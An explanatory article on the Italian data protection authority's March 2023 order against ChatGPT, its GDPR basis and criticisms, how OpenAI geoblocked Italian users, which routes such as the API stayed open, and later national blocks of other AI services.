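# Italy's 2023 ban of ChatGPT and other blocks of AI services ordered by regulators

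## Background: how people reach an AI model and where a regulator can cut them off

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored their access four weeks later. According to Reuters, Italy was the first Western country to ban ChatGPT, even temporarily. Authorities in several countries have since acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and in June 2026 against two models made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. They used different laws and gave their orders to different companies. How much access an order stops depends heavily on those choices, because a website is only one of several ways to reach an AI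 model.

### ChatGPT and the Garante in early 2023

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, four months before Italy's order. It was a free website where anyone could type a request and a large language model would write the reply. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, with about 13 million visitors on an average day (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). In February OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month, at first only for users in the United States. By the time of the order, the free service ran on GPT-3.5 and the paid one on the newer GPT-4.

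The Italian case began with a fault in ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, users opened the service and saw the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own, according to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI confirmed the fault and said that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative and soon also objected to how OpenAI had gathered the text used to train its models.

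The Garante dates from 1997. It is independent of the government, and Parliament elects its four members for seven-year terms, as the Garante's *The Italian Data Protection Authority* explains. Reuters describes it as quicker to intervene than its counterparts in many other EU countries. It fined the telephone company TIM 27.8 million euros in 2020 over telemarketing, and in 2021 it ordered TikTok to protect minors better. The Garante oversees personal data and had no general power over chatbots or over what Italians may read online, so any case it brought against ChatGPT had to be about personal data.

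### The law behind the order

The Garante's main instrument is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. For a chatbot, this includes account details and much of what users type. It also includes facts about named people, many of whom have never used the chatbot, in the web pages that a company collects for training. Processing means almost anything a company can do with such data, from collecting and storing it to disclosing or erasing it.

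Responsibility falls mainly on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how the processing happens. For an AI service, this is normally the provider, the company that runs the service and answers for it to the regulator. National authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) treats OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT.

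The GDPR requires a controller to have a legal basis for processing personal data, and three of the bases it recognises matter for ChatGPT. A company can rely on a contract when it needs the data to deliver what the user signed up for. It can ask for consent, which must be informed and freely given. Or it can claim a legitimate interest, in which case it must name the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned, as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* explains. People whose names appear on scraped web pages have no contract with OpenAI and have not given consent, so legitimate interest is the only one of the three with much chance of covering that kind of training data. For training on users' own data, the Garante told OpenAI in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to stop relying on contract and choose between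 consent and legitimate interest.

The GDPR also applies to companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay, or monitor their behaviour there (Article 3(2)). It therefore covers a free chatbot run from California and open to users in Italy. A foreign company may still not comply, and DeepSeek later denied that European law applied to it.

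A company with offices in the EU deals with a single lead authority in cross-border cases, an arrangement that EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, the EU's own summary of the law, calls the one-stop shop. The lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment, which is usually its central administration in the EU. In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, only a representative who served as a local contact for the authorities, as Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) notes. The Garante could therefore act alone, and so could any of its counterparts. That changed on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI set up an Irish company and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. If OpenAI had done this before March 2023, the Garante would have needed to go through the Irish authority or rely on the GDPR's emergency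 procedure.

The Garante used Article 58(2)(f), which lets an authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Such an order, called a limitation order, applies to the processing of data. The Italian order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (Garante, 2023), contains no instruction to take down a website. OpenAI responded to it by closing ChatGPT to Italy, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023).

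### Four routes to a model

Most people reach an AI model through the provider's own website or app. Until the beginning of March 2023, ChatGPT was available only through OpenAI's website, even to paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023).

On 1 March, four weeks before the Italian order, OpenAI opened an API to the same model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) defines an API, or application programming interface, as a channel through which programs exchange data and instructions. A developer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets the model's reply back without going through the ChatGPT site. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes the model as the one used in the ChatGPT product and gives a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens (the word fragments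 such models process). OpenAI also announced different data rules for the API, under which it would no longer train on what customers sent unless they opted in, and would keep their data for 30 days by default. An objection to how the website handles user data therefore does not automatically apply to the API, even though both use the same model.

People could also reach the model through products that other companies built with the API. Snap had just added a chatbot called My AI to the paid version of Snapchat, the e-commerce company Shopify had a new assistant in its shopping app, and the grocery service Instacart was planning one. A person who uses such a product typically connects to the company that offers it, whose servers then pass the request to OpenAI. Because OpenAI deals with that company, it may not know which country the person is in. The person may not realize that OpenAI is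 involved.

The last route is to download the model and run it, which is possible when the developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Such models are called "open weights". OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022, though it says Whisper can be hard to run. It did not publish the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. DeepSeek published the weights of its main models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without an account and without sending DeepSeek anything they type. Other companies can also host copies and sell access to them. Data protection law also applies to less of this use. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts an individual's purely personal or household activities, which seems to include chatting with a model on a home computer.

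### Where an authority can intervene

The provider is the obvious target for an order, because it controls every route that runs through its own servers. It can turn visitors away, suspend API accounts and impose conditions on the companies that build on its model. But the order works only if the provider complies, whether out of respect for the law or fear of the penalty.

If a provider is unwilling to comply, a regulator can turn to Apple and Google, because they have offices and revenue in most countries and want to keep them. If they remove an app from a country's app store, people there can no longer install it in the usual way, but phones that already have it generally keep it, and the website stays up. This would not have affected ChatGPT in March 2023 because it had no app then.

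Internet access companies are easier still for a national authority to reach, because it can often give them orders directly. They can cut off a site for most of their customers at once. However, they can do little about a product like My AI, because the customer's traffic goes to Snapchat and a block on OpenAI's addresses would not affect it.

An authority can also stop a developer from releasing a model or make the developer withdraw it. For a model that exists only on the servers of its developer and the developer's partners, this is the most complete measure available. A full withdrawal ends the website, the API and the products built on the model all at once, and it can do so even in countries whose own authorities never objected. If the model's weights are to be openly released, an order can keep them from the public only if it comes before publication. A later order can remove the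 official copy, but copies on other people's machines will keep working.

Four technical terms recur in all of this.

A geoblock is a provider's refusal to serve users who appear to be in a given country. The provider usually infers the country from the user's IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet), and sometimes also from a phone number or payment card.

In a network block, internet access companies stop their customers from reaching a site, often by refusing to look up its address. This doesn't require the AI provider's cooperation.

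A virtual private network (VPN) relays a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the user appears to be where the server is. Many people and companies use VPNs for ordinary security, so VPN traffic alone does not prove that anyone is avoiding a block.

Tor is a free network that hides where traffic comes from by relaying it through several volunteers' machines. The website receives the request from the last machine in the chain, which may be in any country.

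### Unavailable, unused, lawful

People who ask whether a ban "worked" may be asking whether the service became unavailable, whether people stopped using it, or whether the unlawful processing stopped. One of these can happen without the others.

Anyone in the country can check whether a service is available by trying to open it from an ordinary connection. Measuring use is much harder, because a blocked user may give up, switch to another chatbot or return through a VPN, and the provider's count of visitors from Italy falls in all three cases. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as demand for VPNs or changes in the work people produce.

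Whether the processing stopped depends on what the company did, and a geoblock shows only a small part of that. The EDPB's taskforce, in William Fry's summary, separates the collection of training data, its preparation and the training itself from the later handling of users' prompts and the model's replies. Blocking Italy ends the flow of new prompts from people there, at least those without a VPN. It does not affect text that OpenAI had already collected about Italians, and a model trained on that text can still answer questions about them from users in France. Read literally, the order of 30 March required more than any geoblock could achieve, because it covered all the personal data of people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

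Conversely, a service can stay open while its data processing is brought closer to the law. That was roughly the Garante's aim in April 2023. According to its press release *ChatGPT*, Italians would get the service back once OpenAI had told people what it did with their data, changed its legal basis for training on users' data, and given users and non-users ways to object. On this view, the closure was a way to put pressure on OpenAI, and what OpenAI changed matters more than how many Italians got round the block. Where an authority wants to keep children away from a chatbot, or to stop people making a certain kind of image, use of the service is a better measure of whether a block worked.

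### Bans on government devices

News reports often use the word "ban" for something narrower, a government's decision about its own computers. For example, on 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude on staff machines. Employees who try to open either one land on Microsoft's assistant Copilot instead, according to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The government's reason was that some staff had been using the services without an agreement with the companies on the security of the information they shared. It had approved Copilot after a risk assessment and some extra safeguards.

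The Swedish government's block applied to the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). Staff could still use both through an internal platform named Intric, Dolejš reports in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. Dolejš adds that the office had restricted DeepSeek earlier and that the Swedish tax agency had a similar block. So the government closed one route to the models and kept another that it could supervise. It acted as an employer. It did not find that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law, and anyone in Sweden could still open ChatGPT on their own computer.

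### The cases

The table lists actions against services open to the public and leaves out device bans. The German entry is a formal notice asking the app stores to decide whether to block the app, and the South Korean action affected only new downloads.

| Date | Country | Authority | Service | Who had to act | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Italy | Garante | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Four weeks, to 28 April 2023 |
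| 30 January 2025 | Italy | Garante | DeepSeek | The Chinese companies behind DeepSeek | No end date in the order |
| February 2025 | South Korea | Personal Information Protection Commission | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek, through the app stores | About ten weeks |
| June 2025 | Germany | Berlin data protection commissioner | DeepSeek's app | Apple and Google | No fixed term |
| January 2026 | Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Grok | Internet access companies | About three weeks |
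| January 2026 | Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Commission | Grok | Internet access companies | Just under two weeks |
| January 2026 | Philippines | National Telecommunications Commission | Grok | Internet access companies | About a week |
| June 2026 | United States | Department of Commerce | Two Anthropic models | Anthropic | Just under three weeks |

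## Issuing the order: the Italian decision of 30 March 2023

### The fault of 20 March

The leak that drew the Garante's attention began in a piece of free software on OpenAI's servers. To reduce the load on its main database, ChatGPT kept some user information in a fast temporary store, which it reached through shared connections. OpenAI explained later that week that if a request was interrupted after it was sent but before the answer came back, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. Usually this produced an error message, but sometimes the leftover data fit the page's format and a user saw someone else's details. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in interrupted requests.

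Strangers mostly saw the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. During a nine-hour window, the fault may also have exposed the names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active paying subscribers. Another subscriber could see these details only by opening the subscription management page or a misdirected confirmation e-mail, so OpenAI thought very few people's data had actually reached a stranger. It fixed the fault the same day and later wrote to everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy.

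The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority. OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, with a count of affected users by country, but did not notify the Garante. According to the Garante's decision of November 2024, OpenAI said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish regulator would pass the information on. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time. The Garante answered that OpenAI did not yet have a lead authority in the EU and should have notified the Garante directly.

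Decision no. 112 does not mention the breach. The order starts from "numerous media reports" about how ChatGPT works and cites neither of the GDPR articles on security and breach notification (32 and 33). The breach appears only in the next day's press release, which VareseNews (2023) reproduced. Although the breach led the Garante to look at ChatGPT, its case was about how the service normally worked.

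### The four allegations

The first allegation was that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This was too sweeping with regard to users, because OpenAI had a privacy policy, which it had updated on 14 March. The Garante later found the policy deficient because it was only in English, new users could not easily read it before entering their data, and it did not properly explain that OpenAI trained its models on users' conversations. OpenAI gave no information to people who had never used ChatGPT. The order cites only Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers data collected from the person concerned, but data from other sources, such as scraped web pages, fall under Article 14, which makes an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort.

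The second was that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI later replied that it relied on legitimate interest, and that it had started to document this in January 2023 and had a first draft on 24 February. The Garante considered this too late, because a company must settle its legal basis before it starts processing data, and ChatGPT had been public since November. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had started as a research preview and that the GDPR did not apply to its work until people in the EU began using it as a service.

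Third, the Garante objected that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true. The press release, in the English version that Otto Schmidt published, mentions tests that confirmed this, but the order gives no example. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Fortune called this provision relatively obscure and its use here a novel legal hurdle for software that regularly makes things up. This allegation had the widest reach of the four, because every large language model makes such mistakes and no notice or consent form would prevent them.

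In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) rejected the defence that search engines also return falsehoods. A person using a search engine can see and judge the sources, whereas ChatGPT produces a finished text whose sources have disappeared in training. A search company can also remove or correct a particular result on request, which did not seem possible for ChatGPT.

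OpenAI's terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 or over, but the company did not check users' ages. The Garante's last allegation was that this exposed younger children to answers unsuited to their development. The lawyer Lucio Scudiero (2023) wrote in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante* that the limit should have been at least 14 under Italian rules, but that the difference hardly mattered because nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to verify children's ages online.

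### How the president could act alone

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order without a vote of the four-member board. An internal rule from 2000 allows this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the board to meet. The board must then ratify the measure at its first available meeting, within thirty days, or the measure lapses. AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reports that the board held an extraordinary session on 8 April and began to study the changes OpenAI had offered. The board ratified the order the same day.

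The limitation took effect when OpenAI received the order. The company had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had already done to comply and to submit anything that might justify its conduct. Several reports, including Fortune's, wrongly described this as the deadline for complying. OpenAI could also challenge the order in court within 60 days, the period for a company based abroad.

If OpenAI ignored the order, the Garante could fine it up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI had projected revenue of less than $30 million for 2022, according to internal documents seen by Fortune, and 4% of that is less than $1.2 million. The maximum fine was therefore 20 million euros, then about $22 million, or more than 70% of the projected revenue. In the order, the Garante also noted that disobedience could bring criminal penalties under Italian law,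 although these would have been hard to enforce against managers in California.

### What the order covered

Decision no. 112 is addressed to OpenAI L.L.C. as the controller of the data processed "through that application", meaning ChatGPT. It doesn't mention the API or Microsoft, which had just added ChatGPT to Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for businesses. The Garante used broader wording in its decision of 11 April, which set the conditions for ChatGPT's return. There it told OpenAI to explain the logic of its processing in all forms of the service ("ChatGPT, APIs, etc"). This suggests that the Garante had by then noticed the other routes to the model, though it did not order OpenAI to close them.

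The Garante gave two reasons for covering the data of everyone in Italy: OpenAI could not tell children from adults, and in any case there were several infringements. The first reason explains why the order covered adult users as well as children, but not why it covered people who had never used ChatGPT. For them, the Garante had to rely on the missing legal basis and the inaccurate answers.

It was also unclear what OpenAI had to do about those people. Fortune could not tell whether the Garante wanted ChatGPT to stop giving answers about Italians, since giving such answers might itself count as processing their data. Azzollini argued that the order did not block the service, because OpenAI could have kept it open while excluding the data in question. She took OpenAI's choice of a geoblock as a sign that it could not separate one group's data from the rest. If so, it also could not correct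 or erase one person's data on request, which the GDPR requires.

Her reading of the order is somewhat generous. She relies on a recital that describes how a company can set selected data aside, but that recital concerns a separate right of individuals to have processing restricted. The Italian text of the GDPR uses the word *limitazione* both for that right and for the power Stanzione used, Article 58(2)(f), which expressly includes a ban. Her practical point still stands, because the order specified neither the data nor the operations it covered, so OpenAI had to work out what compliance meant.

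### The choice the Garante faced

The Garante could have taken the usual course of opening an investigation and leaving ChatGPT running in the meantime. Fortune remarked that European privacy regulators seldom impose a temporary ban when they launch an inquiry. The usual course would have given OpenAI a chance to answer first. The GDPR's preamble says that an authority's measures should be necessary and proportionate, and that a company should have a hearing before a measure that harms it. The Garante sent OpenAI its first list of questions on 4 April, five days after the order. If it had asked earlier, it would have heard of the February draft that claimed legitimate interest, and it might have worded its first two allegations more carefully.

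An ordinary investigation would have been too slow. OpenAI answered those questions on 19 May, the Garante sent more in October, and it reached its final decision in November 2024, nineteen months after the order. Without an interim measure, OpenAI could have kept collecting Italians' conversations throughout that time on terms the Garante considered unlawful.

The Italian authority could also have taken the case to its European colleagues. ChatGPT was the same product everywhere in the EU, and a common decision would have avoided the risk of OpenAI facing 27 different ones. Scudiero pointed out that each national authority was free to follow Italy's example without going through the consistency mechanism, the GDPR's procedure for reaching a common position. He hoped they would not, because he thought "common problems" should have common answers. But OpenAI had no lead authority to take the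 case, and the European route had been slow in the past. Complaints about the legal basis on which Facebook and Instagram used people's data, filed the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, did not lead to a fine until January 2023.

The urgent limitation took effect immediately, so OpenAI bore the burden of any delay. The company wrote on 3 April that it was willing to meet, and its top managers spoke to the whole board by video on 5 April. By 7 April it had sent two letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. The Garante did not try a letter with a short deadline, which might have achieved the same result.

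The weakest part of the order is its case for urgency. It states that the conditions for the president to act alone are met, but it gives no reason and doesn't explain why four people could not confer on 30 March when they managed a video meeting with OpenAI six days later. In a discussion of this omission on an Italian mailing list about internet policy, Antonio (2023) suggested that the breach was probably the real reason. That is plausible, given the press release. However, OpenAI had fixed the fault ten days before the order, and closing ChatGPT to Italy could not help the 440 people whose details the fault might have exposed.

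The week's events may also have influenced the decision. On 29 March, more than a thousand technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on more advanced systems. On 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new commercial releases of GPT-4. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called for investigations in Europe at about the same time, according to WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023). Fortune attributed the Garante's haste to a growing sense of panic. Still, the Garante had used the same procedure against another chatbot eight weeks earlier, before the letter appeared.

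### The precedent: Replika

Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka, lets users design and talk to a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) limited Luka's processing under the same article of the GDPR, and Stanzione had also acted alone under the urgency rule. Several paragraphs of the ChatGPT order repeat the Replika order's wording almost exactly, including the argument that a missing age check justifies a limitation for everyone.

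The evidence against Replika was more specific. Press reports described tests in which the app gave replies wholly unsuited to children, and users had complained in app store reviews of sexually inappropriate content. The Garante confirmed that Luka asked new users only for a name, an e-mail address and their gender, and that the chatbot carried on even when users said they were minors. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's own terms set the limit at 13. Urgency rules exist for this kind of immediate danger, and the ChatGPT order describes nothing comparable. The Replika order was also narrower, covering only the data of users in Italy. Luka could come close to complying by turning those users away, which it did in the app and on its website.

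On 31 March and again on 26 April, Luka asked the Garante to lift the order, and it got a hearing on 31 May. On 22 June, twenty weeks after the order, the Garante agreed to suspend it on six conditions, including an age gate and a plan for keeping minors out, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka also argued that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have been a reason for the Dutch authority to lead the case. The Garante nevertheless kept the case and fined Luka 5 million euros.

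The Garante's *AI* (2025), the press release announcing the fine, says that the infringements alleged in February 2023 had occurred. It also says that Luka's current age check was still deficient in several respects, so the problem that had made the case urgent was only partly solved after more than two years of conditions and promises. The Garante opened a new inquiry into how the company trained its model. An appeal was pending.

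### Objections and replies

The most prominent critic was Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister and leader of the right-wing Lega party. He called the decision "disproportionate" on Sunday 2 April, according to Dubai Eye's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. In Wanted in Rome's English version of his Twitter post, he wrote, "We must not be hypocrites, privacy issues affect practically all online services". He had a point about consistency, since dozens of other services used similar technology and the Garante had singled out the best known, but he had no power to overrule the regulator.

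ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* collected other objections from people in the security industry. Andy Patel of the security company WithSecure, who called the ban an "overreaction", said that Italy had cut itself off from perhaps the most important tool of his generation. He wanted individual organisations to decide what their staff could type into it. That would address the risk to company secrets but would not help private people whose names OpenAI had scraped from the web. Erick Galinkin of Rapid7, another security company, feared that bans would encourage secrecy and concentrate "more power in the hands of tech giants" with the money to train such models. He would have preferred more openness about what data companies collect and how they train on them. ITPro summed up this line of criticism as the view that the ban was a distraction. But the Garante's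 first allegation was that OpenAI had told people too little, so Galinkin disagreed largely with the method.

A third group of critics worried about European coordination. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (2023), the law professors Oreste Pollicino and Giovanni De Gregorio put the "lack of European coordination in regulating this technology" first among the questions the case raised, ahead of whether the measure was effective and proportionate.

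Azzollini gave the fullest defence. Some critics had argued that the GDPR suited AI so badly that the Garante should have held back. She replied that an administrative authority must apply the law, and that it must protect people's rights before it can begin the cooperative dialogue the critics wanted. Her reply answers those who thought the Garante should have done nothing. It is less effective against those who accepted that it had to act but preferred a milder measure, because the GDPR also lets an authority issue a warning or order a company to change its practices by a certain date.

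The Garante answered mostly through its decisions. On 11 April it offered to suspend the limitation if OpenAI met a list of conditions, and in a press release the next day it said that the urgency would then be over. This was in effect a reply on proportionality, since the ban would last only until OpenAI put certain safeguards in place, while the investigation continued separately. The conditions also show what the Garante considered urgent. They required OpenAI to provide notices, ways to object and an age gate, but not to retrain its models or delete what it had scraped. In its final decision, the Garante returned to the breach and added the failure to report it to the list of infringements. A court in Rome later annulled that decision.

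### The rest of Europe

The Irish and French regulators contacted the Garante to learn the basis for its decision. A spokesperson for the Irish commission said, "We will coordinate with all EU data protection authorities in relation to this matter" (Reuters, quoted by CS Hub). Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023) reported that several countries were studying whether they needed harsher measures and whether to take them together.

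Will Richmond-Coggan of the British law firm Freeths told ITPro that other authorities seemed likely to follow Italy if OpenAI could not show that its training complied with the GDPR. Dessislava Savova was more guarded. In an interview quoted in Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), she called the order "a wake-up call" that would start a dialogue in Europe. Her forecast proved more accurate, since no other EU authority blocked ChatGPT.

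On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the order, the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could cooperate and exchange information about possible enforcement. The task force could not issue orders or fines. Its members drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI, and each authority remained free to investigate.

The task force offered only preliminary views in its May 2024 report because several national investigations were still open. It largely shared the Garante's concern about accuracy, saying that warning users about false answers was useful but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. It left open whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest to train on scraped data. By then Ireland had become the lead authority for OpenAI's ongoing processing, and the task force continued to coordinate the national cases about OpenAI's conduct before 15 February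 2024.

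## Carrying out the order: how OpenAI shut out Italian users and what stayed open

### Friday 31 March 2023

The Garante announced its order on the morning of Friday 31 March, but it could not switch off a website that ran on servers abroad, so ChatGPT kept working in Italy until OpenAI blocked access. The Verge's staff could still open ChatGPT through a VPN routed through Milan when *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws* went online that day. The Verge expected OpenAI to need some time to comply, but OpenAI took less than a day.

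That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company had stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, "though we think we are following all privacy laws". He said OpenAI was deferring to the Italian government, according to the Indian newspaper Telangana Today. The government had not made the decision.

From then on, visitors with Italian network addresses saw a notice in place of the chatbot. It said that OpenAI regretted having to disable ChatGPT for users in Italy and had done so "at the request of the Italian Garante", according to ISACA (2023), an association of IT auditors and security managers. The request was an order backed by fines and criminal penalties. OpenAI refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in March and paused renewals so that subscribers would not pay while they were locked out. The Fix's *ChatGPT ban in Italy* (2023)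 reports that subscribers also got an e-mail about the block.

These steps explain why sources disagree about when the ban began. The order is dated 30 March, and the announcement and the geoblock both came on 31 March. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) dates the ban to 1 April, the first full day Italians had no access to the site.

### How far the closure was OpenAI's choice

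Some Italian commentators thought OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to embarrass the regulator. *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023), on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog, argued that the Garante had ordered only a limitation on processing, that OpenAI still had time to fix the problems, and that the company had presumably shut the service to win public sympathy and make the Garante back down.

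The post compares Altman to Silvio Berlusconi, who in 1984 was illegally running three national television networks through local stations. When judges in several cities intervened, Berlusconi could have kept broadcasting locally, but he switched the networks off. Viewers protested in the streets, and the government quickly issued decrees legalising his system.

The comparison fits the publicity better than the law. Berlusconi had a lawful way to stay on air that same day, while OpenAI had no version of ChatGPT that met the Garante's objections and needed four weeks to produce one. OpenAI also could not delay complying, because the limitation applied immediately.

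The Fix pointed out that the Garante had titled its own statement "Il Garante blocca ChatGPT" ("The Garante blocks ChatGPT"). The Fix also doubted that OpenAI could limit the processing of Italians' data without a complete block. This is surely right for new conversations, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. Even Azzollini, who held that the order did not require a block, suspected that OpenAI had no technical alternative.

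OpenAI had more freedom in deciding which of its products to close. It shut the ChatGPT website and left the API running.

### How a provider decides that someone is in Italy

A geoblock usually starts from the visitor's IP address. Internet companies receive these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases match each block to a country. The provider looks up the visitor's address and refuses the connection if the database gives Italy. (Strictly speaking, even this involves some processing of Italians' data, because OpenAI had to read a visitor's address before it could turn the visitor away.)

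The IP address gives the location of the network, which may be in a different country from the user. Someone working in Milan for a German bank may reach the internet through the bank's servers in Frankfurt and so appear to be in Germany. A mobile phone used abroad usually sends its data through its home operator, so a German tourist in Rome can have a German address, and an Italian visiting Berlin can have an Italian one.

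The country of a payment card is harder to get wrong, since the card's first digits identify the bank that issued it. But the bank's country may not be the user's, and only paying subscribers have a card on file. A third source is the mobile number OpenAI asked new users for, whose prefix gives the country that issued it. People who move abroad often keep both their old bank account and their old number.

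| Signal | Whom it wrongly shuts out | Whom it wrongly lets in |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | People abroad on a company network that connects through Italy, or on an Italian phone plan | People in Italy on a foreign company network, a VPN or a foreign phone plan |
| Payment card | Italians living abroad who kept an Italian bank | Residents of Italy who pay with a foreign card |
| Phone number | Emigrants who kept an Italian number | Newcomers to Italy who kept a foreign number |

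Using several signals does not remove these errors. A provider that blocks everyone with at least one Italian signal catches more people in Italy than one that requires two, but it also shuts out more people elsewhere. A company facing a possible fine of 20 million euros has good reason to prefer the one-signal rule, at least for subscriptions that cost $20 a month.

Something like this may have happened to a user who posted in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's own forum. The user, an Italian living abroad, said OpenAI had suspended and refunded their subscription, and they blamed the Italian credit card they had paid with. The account is unverified, and the user could not see OpenAI's reasons. But the explanation is plausible, because someone connecting from another country would not normally have an Italian IP address.

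Another user in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* reported the opposite error. OpenAI told them it had cancelled their subscription but never did, and they kept using ChatGPT through a browser's built-in VPN. If both reports are true, OpenAI applied its billing rule unevenly. They also suggest that access to the site depended on the IP address, while the card mattered mainly for subscriptions.

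OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press. One forum user still could not subscribe to Plus, despite trying three kinds of credit card and eight browsers. Another had no trouble and reported being offered a free month. The first user's problem may have been left over from the pause on Italian subscriptions, or it may have been an ordinary payment fault.

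The Garante's order also didn't match what OpenAI could measure. It covered people "established" in Italy, which on its natural meaning includes a resident of Rome on a business trip to Paris and excludes a French tourist in Rome. A block based on IP addresses gets both wrong. In its decision of 11 April, the Garante applied several of its conditions to users "connecting from Italy", which is much closer to what an IP address shows and is something a provider can carry out.

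### What still worked

People in Italy could still use the API. The user who opened the forum thread, a developer, reported that it was running and saw no logic in the decision. Several people with developer access also told The Fix that the API still worked. Forum users noticed that Italy was still on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and one suggested changing the entry to "Italy (with certain exceptions)".

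Microsoft's search engine Bing had a chat feature that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The same forum user reported that it still worked, though they said in a later post that they had not tried it again that day. Bing was probably the closest substitute for people who wanted to ask a chatbot questions in ordinary language, and it required no programming. The evidence that it worked in these weeks is weaker than for the API, because it consists of a few users' reports.

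GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, also stayed available, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, who studied how the ban affected programmers. GitHub, a Microsoft company, built Copilot with OpenAI. Kreitmeir and Raschky consider Copilot more accurate than ChatGPT for code, so some of the people who depended most on OpenAI's technology at work may have lost little. But Copilot could not fully replace ChatGPT, because it completed code that a programmer had begun, while ChatGPT could write a whole program from a description.

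On 1 April, the first day of the block, the Italian outlet Business24 (2023) listed substitutes for ChatGPT and noted that some were based on ChatGPT itself. It recommended specialised tools such as DeepL Write for translation and Midjourney for images, as well as several chatbots that closely resembled ChatGPT.

The ban did not cover Anthropic's Claude or Google's Bard, two big rival chatbots launched a few weeks earlier, but it is less clear whether ordinary users in Italy could open them. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both remained accessible. This is doubtful for Bard, which Google had opened only in the United States and Britain and did not bring to the EU until July. Anthropic was then giving access to Claude mainly to businesses and developers who applied for it.

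Some small sites and apps also passed their users' messages to OpenAI through the API. When a forum member asked whether one such site worked in Italy, the developer who had started the thread said it did, but called it mediocre because it would not write code and tended to go off topic. The developer had built several small ChatGPT-style programs for daily work and supposed that everyone on the forum had done the same. Another member offered a free chat app to anyone who wanted it.

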